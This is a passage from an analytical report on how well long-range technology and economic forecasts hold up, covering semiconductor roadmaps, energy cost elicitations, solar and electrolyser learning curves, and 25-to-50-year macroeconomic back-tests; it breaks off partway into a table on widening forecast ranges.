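The semiconductor industry also published long-range forecasts, called roadmaps, based on past trends and expert judgement about coming manufacturing methods. These can be compared with the statistical forecasts, although the roadmaps gave target values without probabilities.

The roadmaps of the 1990s forecast that feature sizes would shrink more slowly than they did. The 1994 American edition projected a new node every three years, but the industry moved to a two-year cycle. The 1999 international roadmap projected 35-nanometre features in 2014, according to the 2000 update of *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) moved that date up to 2012.

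The roadmap's 2003 edition still forecast a return to a new node every three years. Intel kept introducing one every two years until 2014, so the roadmap seems to have been too cautious again. But it was almost exactly right about the area each transistor needs, which it implied would shrink by about 21% a year. Intel's figures show the same rate from 2002 to 2012, because its nodes came sooner than forecast but each reduced the area by only 38% instead of 50%. Flamm suspects that Intel's figures are partly trend estimates, since they show the same reduction for five nodes in a row.

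A roadmap could also have improved the memory price forecast. The 1999 edition projected that DRAM density would rise from 0.20 billion bits per square centimetre in 1999 to 18.5 billion in 2014, a growth rate of 0.30. Flamm notes that the cost of processing an area of silicon had stayed nearly constant over long periods. If that had continued, the price per bit would have fallen at the same rate of 0.30, much more slowly than the past trend of 0.46.

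| Date | Extending the price trend | Roadmap density, constant cost per area | Actual price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $10 | $49 | $30 |
| 2020 | $0.10 | $2.40 | $3 |
| March 2026 | $0.0065 | $0.39 | $11.56 |

The roadmap method's forecast was much closer in 2020, although it meant extending the roadmap's rate beyond 2014. By March 2026, its forecast was also too low by a factor of 30. This is only one comparison, made with knowledge of the outcome, but it suggests that forecasters should ask what would have to happen physically for a price trend to continue. Here, prices had been falling faster than the expected increase in density could explain.

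Roadmaps could also be wrong about the most important parts of a technology. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) includes an account of the American roadmap, apparently written in the mid-1990s, that predicted no major physical limits to improving chip productivity for 15 to 20 years. Density kept improving for that long, but clock speeds stalled within about ten years.

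Some forecasts based on roadmaps later appeared alongside historical data. The source notes for Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle* show that its clock speeds for 2001 to 2016 came from the 2002 roadmap. A reader could have mistaken those 15 years of projected growth for historical data.

Roadmaps also influenced the progress they predicted. Chipmakers and equipment suppliers used them to coordinate their work, and ITRS notes that companies often treated the figures as targets to beat. Flamm credits this coordination with helping speed up the node cycle in the mid-1990s. A roadmap's accuracy is therefore partly a result of companies following a shared plan, which makes it weaker evidence of how predictable a technology would be without one.

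### How much can one technology family show?

The six semiconductor measures share causes, so they are not independent tests. Smaller features increase density and reduce the cost of both processors and memory, so a delay in manufacturing technology can slow several trends at once. Cheaper computers also help engineers design better chips, and computer sales fund much of the research. Counting every slowdown as a separate break would overstate how much evidence the record gives about how often breaks occur.

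Still, the trends changed at different times. Clock speed stalled around 2004, DRAM prices stopped falling for several years after 2011, and Intel's two-year node cycle ended in 2014. Density kept growing after clock speed stalled, so a forecaster who used that growth as evidence that processors would keep getting faster would have been wrong about their speed, despite being right about the manufacturing technology.

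Hard disks are a partial exception to the shared causes. Their storage density depends on different physics, but they are also computer parts, so they share much of the same demand. DigiPen's notes include a disk that cost $5,000 per gigabyte in 1990, compared with about $0.09 in April 2010. This gives an average growth rate of −0.55, close to Farmer and Lafond's −0.58.

Another problem is that choosing Moore's law as a test case means choosing a trend that had already lasted. Few people would know about it if transistor counts had stopped doubling after ten years. Hard disks, transistors and DRAM also had the second, third and fourth fastest falls in cost among Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, and some of the fastest average rates in such a group may be partly due to luck.

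Luck probably explains little of these average growth rates. With the volatilities above, their standard errors are about 0.04 to 0.07, so all three rates would still be fast after a generous correction for luck. Selection matters more for estimating the chance of a break. A forecaster who uses Moore's law alone to estimate how long growth usually lasts will tend to expect too few breaks.

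## How have probabilistic forecasts of energy costs turned out?

Reconstructed forecasts, such as those for memory prices, always involve some hindsight. Energy costs allow a stricter test because experts stated ranges for them years in advance. Actual costs often fell outside those ranges. Ranges from simple trend models did much better, although costs mostly fell faster than either kind of forecast predicted.

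### Experts and models compared

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask experts for a probability distribution instead of a single number. An expert might give a median and a 90% range for the cost in 2030, often for several levels of research funding.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' probabilistic forecasts with those from four models based on either Wright's law or Moore's law. They ran the models from various past years and checked both kinds of forecast against 2019 costs. Their database covers 32 energy technologies, but only six had both expert forecasts and observed costs.

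The models clearly outperformed the experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study with comments from its authors, reports that the models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost. Some of the four models' ranges contained it more often than others'. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies.

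Both methods' median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, as government policies and market forces sped up progress in many technologies at once. A model that extends past growth rates would miss such a change.

It is less clear that forecasters should now expect faster progress than the models predict. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the six outcomes were independent, at least five would be too high about 11% of the time. Energy technologies share policies, suppliers and interest rates, so the real chance is higher. The longest forecasts covered only ten years, and all of them ended in 2019. In Farmer and Lafond's back-test, forecasts had the opposite bias at long horizons. Correcting every forecast for the surprises of the 2010s could therefore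 make long-range forecasts worse.

### Why narrow ranges did worse

A narrow range is likely to miss the actual cost unless its median is accurate. If an expert and a model both give a median of $100 for a cost that turns out to be $55, the expert's range of $77 to $130 misses it, but the model's range of $40 to $250 includes it. Narrow ranges are useful when experts know more, but here the experts did not know enough to justify them.

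The same overconfidence may affect forecasts that nobody can check yet. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did for ten technologies in 2030. In *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini describe overconfidence as a persistent problem in elicitations. They combined 16 surveys of 169 experts and found that the choice of experts and the survey design can affect the answers, so the way researchers ask may cause part of the problem.

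Experts may also place the median too high. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, discuss a possible pessimism bias, in which experts focus too much on obstacles and overlook ways around them. People may be bad at imagining the combined effect of many small improvements. The researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz another possible reason, which is that experts risk ridicule if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast.

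Experts have also been far too optimistic, so pessimism cannot fully explain their errors. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Trancik and colleagues note that forecasters underestimated progress in renewables but overestimated it in nuclear power. Much wider forecast ranges would have helped in both cases.

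Experts remain useful where a technology has little or no cost record, or where they know of a coming change that the record does not show, such as the heat problem that ended the rise in clock speeds. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* uses a newer method, in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. Experts may judge these better than cost. Sievert and colleagues then matched the ratings to the learning rates of similar technologies. A learning rate is the percentage fall in cost each time cumulative production doubles. The resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. This is encouraging, but it covers only three technologies, and wide ranges overlap with outcomes more easily than narrow ones.

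### A solar forecast from 2013

Enough time has passed to check Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar module prices. They started from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and used a growth rate of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 past yearly changes. They set the autocorrelation parameter, *θ*, to 0.63, the higher of their two estimates.

These numbers give a median of $0.25 for 2025, in 2013 dollars. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.82, so the 90% range is about $0.06 to $0.95.

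The actual price depends on the market, because American tariffs kept modules much more expensive in the United States than in China. Wholesale prices in 2025 were roughly $0.10 a watt in China and $0.28 in the United States. American consumer prices rose by about 38% between 2013 and 2025, so these prices equal about $0.07 and $0.20 in 2013 dollars. The last two columns show the forecast probability of a price at or below each figure, with and without autocorrelation.

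| Market | Rough 2025 price per watt | In 2013 dollars | Probability, *θ* = 0.63 | Probability, *θ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.28 | $0.20 | 41% | 37% |
| China | $0.10 | $0.07 | 7% | 2% |

The American price was close to the median. The Chinese price was just inside the 90% range, whose lower bound was about $0.09 in 2025 money. A price that low required an average growth rate of −0.20, twice the forecast rate.

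Without autocorrelation, the range would have been $0.09 to $0.67, and the Chinese price would have been clearly outside it. The forecast avoided that miss because Farmer and Lafond used a wider range, fitted to forecast errors for other technologies. This is one outcome for one technology, from the same period of fast progress that Meng and colleagues studied, so it adds little independent evidence.

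The same forecast gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, after inflation. That outcome now looks very unlikely, although prices do sometimes rise, as they did slightly in early 2021 when polysilicon became much more expensive.

### Forecasting the cost of a whole energy system

A planner usually cares about the total cost of an energy system, which depends on many technologies. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) forecasts this total for three scenarios. The world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050 in the Fast Transition and by around 2070 in the Slow Transition, while fossil fuels continue to dominate in the No Transition scenario.

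For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water), they used a version of Wright's law with permanent random shocks. They then combined the forecasts in five steps:

1. Specify how much energy or storage each technology provides in each year until 2070.
2. Simulate one possible path of costs for each technology, given that deployment.
3. Multiply costs by quantities and add up the results, including the cost of infrastructure.
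4. Discount future spending to get a single present cost for the scenario.
5. Repeat this many times, so that the simulated totals form a forecast distribution.

The Fast Transition had about an 80% chance of costing less than No Transition, whatever the discount rate. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%. The Fast Transition also had a wider range of possible costs, because it relied more on technologies whose future costs are uncertain.

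The uncertainty in the total cost depends on whether forecast errors for different technologies are correlated. Suppose four technologies each account for a quarter of spending, and the standard deviation of each one's cost is 40% of its expected value. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 20% of its expected value, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. If the errors always move together, it stays at 40%. The faster progress of the 2010s affected several technologies at once, which suggests that real errors are partly correlated. Meng and colleagues say that future forecasts should represent these correlations better.

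The 80% figure also assumes that the world deploys each technology exactly as the scenario specifies. But if batteries stayed expensive, people would buy fewer of them and use something else. Way and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this response exaggerates the upper end of their cost range. To make an unconditional forecast, a planner would also have to predict deployment, perhaps from adoption curves, and include the error in that prediction.

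### How the component forecasts compare

Way and colleagues back-tested their method on the four technologies, using actual deployment in the years after each forecast. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but because the record was short and volatile, their ranges were wide enough to allow for the larger errors.

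Their method compares especially well with the integrated assessment models that inform international climate policy, which represent the economy and the energy system together. Nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the ten years, the average projection implied a fall to 77% of the original cost, while the actual cost fell to 20%.

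The actual cost would have fallen outside the average projection's range even if that range had been widened using Farmer and Lafond's parameters for solar modules. Those parameters give a 90% range that extends a factor of about 3.3 either side of the forecast after ten years, and the actual cost was lower than projected by a factor of 3.9. A forecast that costs would fall by 10% a year, close to the long-run trend, would have been too high by a factor of only 1.8, well inside such a range.

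The projections were poor partly because many of the models included a floor, a minimum below which the cost could not fall. Solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors, so Way and colleagues did not use any. Floors can still exist, though. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's wind forecast, the total cost levels off because only the turbines keep getting cheaper. A floor based on the parts of a technology that are not improving is easier to defend than one based on a general feeling that costs have fallen far enough.

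For 2050, the Fast Transition forecast gives a surprisingly narrow 95% range for solar electricity of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20. Extending Farmer and Lafond's module forecast by 30 years gives a 95% range with a factor of more than 400. The two forecasts measure different costs, and deployment slows in the Fast Transition, so an error in the learning rate compounds over fewer doublings. Even so, the comparison shows how strongly the result depends on the chosen cost record and model. The back-tests that support both methods covered forecasts of at most 20 years ahead.

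Later evidence on the four technologies is mixed:

- **Solar:** Baumgärtner and Farmer's 2026 medians for 2050, between $8 and $15, are well inside the earlier range.
- **Batteries:** *Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset from October 2025, notes that many projections used in energy models are still too pessimistic about both batteries and solar. This supports the direction of Way and colleagues' disagreement with those models, but does not test their ranges.
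- **Wind:** Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, estimated a learning rate for onshore wind of 35–46% over roughly the five years to 2020, two to four times the long-run trend. The learning rate in Wright's law can evidently change too, so replacing time with production does not remove the problem of a changing trend. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts expected those declines by 2050. Over 30 years, that means a growth rate of only about −0.02, a sharp slowdown. Experts who gave similar answers in the past would have been too pessimistic, but this time the slow-moving costs of building wind farms give them a better case.
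- **Electrolysers:** The Fast Transition assumes that deployment keeps growing at its earlier exponential rate for two decades. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, report that by 2024 developers had announced 520 gigawatts of projects worldwide, but only 20 gigawatts had reached a final investment decision. If deployment falls short, Wright's law predicts higher costs than in the scenario.

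The electrolyser case also shows why these forecasts are hard to score. If electrolysers cost more than forecast because fewer were deployed than assumed in the forecast, the error would not count against Wright's law. But anyone who had planned on cheap hydrogen would still face higher costs than they expected.

### Nuclear power and fossil fuels

Nuclear power and solar modules both came into use in the 1950s. Solar modules have since become thousands of times cheaper, while the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants has generally risen by a factor of two or three. A forecaster in 1960 who knew only that both technologies were new and promising could not have predicted which one would get cheaper.

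Nuclear costs did not rise everywhere. Atouife and Jenkins point to evidence from South Korea that local experience can make reactors cheaper. A global average may therefore hide learning within one country, as well as differences between reactor designs. Way and colleagues used global costs and estimated that, at a discount rate of 1.4%, a scenario in which nuclear power replaced most fossil fuels would cost about $25 trillion more than the No Transition scenario.

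Oil, gas and coal prices, adjusted for inflation, have had no lasting trend. Companies became much better at finding and extracting fuel, but they also used up the easiest deposits, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

For about a decade ahead, a random walk describes these prices fairly well. Over longer periods, high prices tend to fall and low prices tend to rise, so Way and colleagues used a model that pulls the price back towards a long-run average. In the mean-reverting models described earlier, the growth rate returned to an average but the level could drift without limit. Because this model pulls back the level itself, its forecast range eventually stops widening. Their 95% range for oil in 2050 is $20 to $110 a barrel, so the top is only 5.5 times the bottom.

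Way and colleagues argue that solar is less uncertain than oil in absolute terms, because its range spans $38 per megawatt-hour and oil's spans $90 per barrel. A barrel of oil contains about 1.7 megawatt-hours of heat, so oil's range is about $53 per megawatt-hour. The gap is smaller in these common units, although it would widen after counting the energy that engines waste.

A forecaster can also compare an improving technology with one that has no trend. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose cost stayed the same on average. At a growth rate of −0.10, the median solar cost takes 11 years to fall to the competitor's level. By their formula, solar has a 78% chance of being cheaper after 20 years if the competitor's cost is constant, and a 71% chance if it is as volatile as solar's. More volatility makes it less certain which technology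 will be cheaper, but it doesn't change the date at which the chances are equal.

### When the form of the learning curve is uncertain

Wright's law requires a count of past production, and for a new technology it is not obvious what to count. Electrolysers, for example, come in two main commercial types. Alkaline electrolysers use fairly cheap materials such as nickel, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers need platinum and iridium and rely on different factories and suppliers. Experience with one type may or may not reduce the cost of the other.

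By the end of 2024, the world had installed 22.6 gigawatts of alkaline electrolysers but only 1.1 gigawatts of PEM electrolysers. If the two types share one learning curve, PEM starts from their combined 23.7 gigawatts, and the next doubling requires a lot of new production. If PEM has its own curve, it starts from 1.1 gigawatts and can double very quickly.

Atouife and Jenkins calculated how much buyers would have to spend on PEM stacks, the core of the machine, to halve their cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. With a learning rate of 20%, the total is about $60 billion if learning is shared, but only about $3 billion if it is separate. Reaching $100 per kilowatt would take more than $890 billion if learning is shared, or about $41 billion if it is separate.

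The table compares this choice with uncertainty about the learning rate. It uses Wright's law to show how much new capacity would halve the cost, given the same starting capacities.

| Learning rate | Shared learning | Separate learning |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 430 GW | 20 GW |
| 20% | 180 GW | 8 GW |
| 25% | 100 GW | 5 GW |

Raising the learning rate from 15% to 25% reduces the required capacity by a factor of about four, while switching from shared to separate learning reduces it by a factor of more than 20. A forecaster who tried several learning rates but only one kind of curve would miss most of the uncertainty.

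Separate learning gives a lower PEM cost than shared learning only if buyers choose enough PEM electrolysers, because only PEM production then lowers the cost. Suppose companies install another 100 gigawatts of electrolysers. If half of them are PEM, the PEM stack cost falls from $600 to about $350 per kilowatt with shared learning and about $170 with separate learning. If all of them are alkaline, the PEM cost still falls to about $350 with shared learning but stays at $600 with separate learning. The forecaster therefore has to predict which type buyers will choose as well as how much they will buy.

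Trade barriers could further split learning among manufacturers. If Chinese and Western manufacturers no longer learn from each other, each group has to build up its own experience, and it takes more production in total for both to reach the same cost.

The electrolyser stack is less than half of the cost of a typical project. Most of the rest goes on supporting equipment, design and construction. Experience in these areas may stay within a country because labour, permits and regulations are local. Atouife and Jenkins found that, with a 10% learning rate for these costs, the choice between local and global learning changes the projected 2030 cost in the United States by about $215 per kilowatt. Combined with the uncertainty about stacks, this changes the cost of American hydrogen by up to about $0.75 per kilogram. Hydrogen made from natural gas costs about $1 per kilogram there, so the choice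 of learning curve could affect whether electrolysis appears competitive in a forecast.

This uncertainty matters most early in a technology's life. Once production has grown far beyond its starting level, a few gigawatts of early experience hardly affect the total, and the shared and separate curves fall at similar rates if both types keep growing equally fast. Until then, a forecaster can give each plausible curve a probability and combine the resulting cost distributions, as with uncertain growth regimes. Those probabilities would have to come mostly from knowledge of factories and supply chains, since a short cost record is rarely enough to distinguish between the curves.

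## Which methods stay calibrated over 25 to 50 years?

Most technology records are too short to answer this question, because testing one 50-year forecast based on 20 years of data requires a 70-year record. The pooled technology back-tests stopped at 20 years.

Economists have yearly figures for growth, inflation and interest rates going back to about 1870 in more than a dozen countries. Forecasting these series is a similar problem to forecasting technology, because it also means predicting an average growth rate over a period that is long compared with the record. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is the closest match because better technology is one of the main reasons it rises.

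### Summarising a record by a few slow waves

The ups and downs of individual years reveal little about average growth over the next 50, so Müller and Watson keep only the slow movements in a series. They calculate its average and measure how closely it follows each of 12 cosine waves. The slowest wave falls from its highest point at the start of the record to its lowest at the end, so it captures a gradual slowdown or acceleration. The fastest completes six full cycles, or one about every 11 years in American data for 1947 to 2014. The method reduces the roughly 270 quarterly observations in that data to 13 numbers.

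Using more waves would make the ranges somewhat narrower, but faster movements can distort a long-range forecast if they follow a different pattern from the slow ones. A short record also has few slow waves to measure. Lunsford and West use about one wave for every six years of data, which would give only three for the running example.

### Averaging over degrees of persistence

The forecaster also needs to know how long an unusual growth rate lasts. Müller and Watson describe this with a number, *d*, which is not the same as the persistence *ρ* in the mean-reverting model. If *d* is 0, growth varies around a constant average and an unusual year soon stops affecting later growth. If *d* is 1, the growth rate follows a random walk, so a change lasts until another change offsets it. Between 0 and 1, unusual growth fades very slowly. If *d* is negative, fast growth tends to give way to slow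 growth, which pulls the level back towards its old trend.

The data rarely determine the value of *d* precisely. For American output per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, while for inflation the best fit is 0.65. Müller and Watson start by treating every value between −0.4 and 1 as equally likely. They then calculate a forecast distribution for each value and average the results, giving more weight to values that fit the slow waves better.

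The averaged range can still be too narrow. For some patterns of growth, a 90% range contains the outcome only 81% of the time. The hardest pattern to guard against is a drifting growth rate with large yearly shocks, because the shocks hide the drift. Müller and Watson therefore widen the range until it contains the outcome at least 90% of the time for every pattern they consider, including drifting and mean-reverting rates.

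The table shows their 90% ranges for American labour productivity from 2014. The last column gives the widened range as a multiple of 2014 output per hour.

| Horizon | Average yearly growth, before widening | Average yearly growth, after widening | Output per hour, after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0% to 3.2% | 0.0% to 3.4% | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 25 years | 0.0% to 3.0% | −0.2% to 3.1% | 0.95 to 2.2 |
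| 50 years | 0.0% to 3.1% | −0.6% to 3.6% | 0.7 to 6.0 |
| 75 years | 0.0% to 3.2% | −0.9% to 3.9% | 0.5 to 19 |

Before any widening, the range for average growth is about three percentage points wide at every horizon, so uncertainty about the logarithm of the level grows in proportion to the horizon. That is faster than it would grow from future shocks alone, but slower than in a model where the growth rate drifts.

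Müller and Watson had too little history to back-test forecasts over decades, so they used daily financial data. They predicted half a year from one year of data, which keeps the horizon long compared with the record. For the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, this gave 115 non-overlapping forecasts. The 90% ranges contained 24% of outcomes when the model assumed a constant average, 73% after averaging over *d*, and 85% after widening. For share returns, which have little persistence, all three versions were close to 90%. This test has far more trials than any with yearly data, but changes in financial markets over a few months may not resemble changes in growth over decades.

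Ranges can also be too wide if volatility falls. The constant-average version, applied to American data for 1901 to 1946, gives a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for yearly growth in output per person over the following 46 years. Growth was 2.1%, near the middle of that range. But it became much steadier after the war, and a range based on post-war volatility would have been only 1.3% to 2.4%. Müller and Watson add that a large enough break after the forecast date can make any method fail.

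### A back-test with 150 years of data

Lunsford and West (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2026) tested forecasts of ten economic variables. Five were the growth rates of output per person, labour productivity, consumer prices, the money supply and population. The others were share returns, short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates, and investment as a share of output. They had data from 7 to 18 countries for each variable, or 136 series in total.

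Their first forecasts used 48 years of data, typically 1871 to 1918. They then moved forward one year at a time, once with a fixed 48-year window and once with all the data up to that date. At each step they gave a 68% range for the variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, using six models:

- **Constant average:** each year's value is a fixed average plus an independent shock.
- **Mean-reverting:** part of each deviation from the average carries over to the next year.
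- **Random walk:** the latest value is the best forecast, and every change is permanent.
- **Slow waves:** three versions of Müller and Watson's method, with *d* = 0, with *d* = 1, and averaged over *d*.

Lunsford and West use "random walk" for a model in which the growth rate itself wanders. The random walk with drift that researchers use for technology costs has a constant growth rate, so it corresponds to Lunsford and West's constant-average model. A reader who missed this could take evidence for one kind of random walk as evidence for the other.

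*Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) gives separate results for each variable. The table shows median coverage for productivity growth and short-term interest rates, which would be 68% for a calibrated model.

| Model | Productivity growth, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Short-term interest rates, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
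|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 56% | 58% | 57% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Mean-reverting | 63% | 59% | 58% | 46% | 30% | 26% |
| Random walk | 97% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Slow waves, *d* = 0 | 61% | 57% | 50% | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| Slow waves, *d* = 1 | 77% | 86% | 91% | 50% | 34% | 44% |
| Slow waves, averaged over *d* | 71% | 65% | 50% | 42% | 25% | 32% |

### Productivity growth

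The constant-average model's ranges for productivity growth were somewhat too narrow at every horizon. If the errors were normally distributed, coverage of 57% would mean that a typical error was about a quarter larger than the model predicted. Its 90% range would then contain about 81% of outcomes.

Allowing for mean reversion hardly helped beyond ten years. Productivity growth has little correlation from one year to the next, so the fitted model typically carried over only a tenth of each year's deviation from the average. Its forecasts were therefore almost the same as those from assuming a constant average growth rate.

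Such a low correlation does not rule out a slow drift. If the growth rate in the running example drifts in steps of 0.02, the correlation between successive years is also only about 0.1 over a 20-year record, yet the drift raises the error variance of a 20-year forecast fivefold. A mean-reverting model fitted to those data would miss most of that increase, because it would treat the large yearly shocks and the slow drift as a single process. None of the six models separates the two the way the drifting-rate model does, so Lunsford and West's results do not test the drifting-rate model directly.

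By contrast, the random walk's ranges contained nearly every outcome but were too wide to be useful. In the running example, this method would treat every year-to-year change in growth as permanent, so its 90% range after 20 years would extend a factor of about 260,000 above and below the median, compared with 10.7 for the drifting-rate model.

The interval score penalises this excess width. Lunsford and West grouped productivity growth with five other variables that had fairly low persistence. For this group, the random walk's typical score at 25 years was five times as bad as the constant average's. The mean-reverting model and the average over *d* had wider ranges than the constant average, which gave them much better coverage but about the same score.

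### Variables with lasting changes

Interest rates can stay high or low for decades, so their past average is a poor guide to the future. The constant-average model's 68% ranges for short-term rates contained at most about one outcome in ten. The random walk did best, but its ranges were still too narrow at 25 years. It did far worse on long-term rates, where its ranges contained 46%, 24% and 29% of outcomes at the three horizons, and no other model did much better.

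For all four persistent variables together, the random walk's median coverage was 70% at 10 years, 72% at 25 and 78% at 50. Coverage varied widely between series. At 25 years, a quarter of the results were below 39% and another quarter were above 84%.

Averaging over *d* should help a forecaster who does not know how persistent a variable is, but at 25 years the resulting 68% ranges contained only 39% of outcomes for the persistent variables. Lunsford and West tested the average without Müller and Watson's extra widening of the ranges, which might have raised this figure.

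A forecaster cannot tell from 20 yearly changes whether a technology's growth rate behaves like productivity growth or like an interest rate. A mean-reverting model may be only slightly overconfident at 25 years in the first case, but it could miss most of the time in the second.

### Why no model passed at 50 years

Lunsford and West concluded that some models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none at 50. For productivity growth, the constant average had a median coverage of 57% at 50 years, which looks no worse than at 10. But half of the individual countries' results fell outside 26% to 79%, and each country had at most two non-overlapping 50-year periods.

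The forecasts were also too low. For the four models with the narrowest ranges, between 42% and 53% of 50-year outcomes for the less persistent variables fell in the top fifth of the forecast distribution, compared with 20% for a calibrated forecast. This is probably because the forecasts relied heavily on data from before the Second World War, and growth and inflation were higher in many countries afterwards. The 18 countries went through the war and the recovery together, so they provide far fewer than 18 independent trials.

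Simulations avoid the shortage of historical data, but in those reported in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (2020), every method's coverage was still below its stated level and fell further as the horizon grew.

### Learning from 113 countries at once

Pooling data from many countries can make up for some of the missing history. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) models output per person in 113 countries together, which gives narrower ranges than using each country's data alone. In an earlier version, *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (2019), each country's output follows a shared global path plus a deviation of its own. The global growth rate can drift, but it returns very slowly to a long-run average. The countries' deviations also shrink slowly, with half-lives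 mostly between 78 and 502 years.

South Korea shows why pooling data across countries helps. Extrapolating from its own record alone extends its rapid growth, giving a median forecast for output per person in 100 years that is more than six times that of the United States. In the pooled model, growth slows as a country catches up with richer ones, because growth slowed that way elsewhere.

The pooled ranges are still wide. For the United States, the 67% range for average growth over the next 100 years is 0.7% to 2.6% a year. Output per person would double at the low end and grow about 13-fold at the high end.

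Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the global growth rate, which has only one historical record, however many countries are in the data. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data barely changed their prior for how much this rate varies over the long run. When they shifted the prior towards more variation, the forecast ranges widened and the median growth forecast fell. Pooling data across technologies would have the same limitation. It could show how individual technologies depart from a common pattern, but it would provide much less information about changes that affect them all, such as the policies that sped up progress in clean energy.

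Müller and colleagues also back-tested the pooled model over 20 to 40 years. For forecasts made in 1977, about half the countries had outcomes, measured relative to the global path, in the lowest quarter of their forecast distributions. Forecasts made in 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. They had only six overlapping forecasts of the global path, too few to test that part of the model.

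### Is national productivity a fair guide to a single technology?

The case for using economic data is that economic and technology forecasters face the same statistical problem. Large yearly shocks can hide slow changes in the growth rate, and forecasters have to predict far ahead from a record that contains few such changes. Productivity also depends on technology, so changes in research or investment can affect both. Without economic data, forecasters have almost no evidence about horizons beyond 20 years.

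An economy contains thousands of technologies. When one reaches its limits, companies can invest in another, which keeps national growth fairly steady. But growth in a single technology can stall, as it did for processor clock speeds. A new product can also replace the technology, which ends its record.

Mean reversion is also harder to justify for a technology than for a country. A poor country can adopt methods that already work in richer ones, which is a reason to expect its growth to return towards a common path. Developers of a frontier technology have no more advanced version to copy, and if the technology nears a physical limit, its growth rate may settle at zero instead of its past average.

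Such limits matter more when growth is faster. At 2% a year, an economy becomes about 2.7 times as productive in 50 years. A technology improving at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year would become about 40 million times better. No country's productivity record shows whether growth can continue through an improvement that large.

These differences make the negative results more useful than the positive ones. If assuming a constant growth rate produces ranges that are too narrow for whole economies, it probably does the same for single technologies, whose growth can change more abruptly. But a mean-reverting model's fair performance on economic variables at 25 years is only weak evidence that it would work for a technology.

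The comparison is more convincing for a broad measure, such as computation per dollar, than for a narrow one, such as clock speed, because new kinds of hardware can keep the broad measure improving. Even so, the jump in the growth rate of computation per dollar around the Second World War was about 40 times as large as the typical swings in American productivity growth since then. Those swings took productivity growth only about 0.01 above or below its average for a decade or so at a time.

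## Can a forecast be widened until it is calibrated?

A forecaster can keep a simple model and widen its ranges instead of modelling how the growth rate changes. If a method's 90% ranges have contained only 60% of past outcomes, the forecaster widens them until they contain 90%. But a width that fits past forecasts may not fit the next one, especially if it extends further ahead.

### Four ways to widen a range

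A forecaster can widen a forecast by judgement, for example by doubling a range because the model leaves out wars and new inventions. This needs no data, but it assumes people know how wrong they are likely to be. The overconfident expert ranges for energy costs suggest they often don't.

Another option is to multiply the standard deviation by the same factor at every horizon. This assumes that the model is right about how errors grow with the horizon, and wrong only about their size. Choosing *θ* = 0.63 to match observed errors, as Farmer and Lafond did, has nearly this effect at long horizons.

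A forecaster with a long enough record can build the range from past errors at the same horizon, such as ten-year errors for a ten-year forecast. This works however errors grow with the horizon, but only if future errors resemble past ones.

The last method, fitted recalibration, uses a formula to convert the model's probabilities into the frequencies observed in a back-test. It can stretch one side of the distribution more than the other, but it assumes the model will be wrong about new technologies in the same way it was about old ones.

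If nobody has observed an error at the target horizon, forecasters can't build a range from past errors at that horizon. The other methods still produce a range, but its width then depends on an assumption about how errors grow beyond the longest horizon tested.

### One factor cannot fit every horizon

Suppose the growth rate in the running example drifts in yearly steps of 0.02, but the forecaster uses the constant-rate model. After 20 years, the standard deviation is 0.63 in the constant-rate model and 1.44 in the drifting-rate model, so multiplying the first by 2.28 makes them match. The table applies the same factor at other horizons, and its last column compares the widths of the ranges in logarithms.

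| Horizon | 90% factor, constant rate | Constant rate, widened by 2.28 | Drifting rate | Widened range relative to drifting-rate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 times as wide |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 times as wide |
| 20 years | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | Equal |
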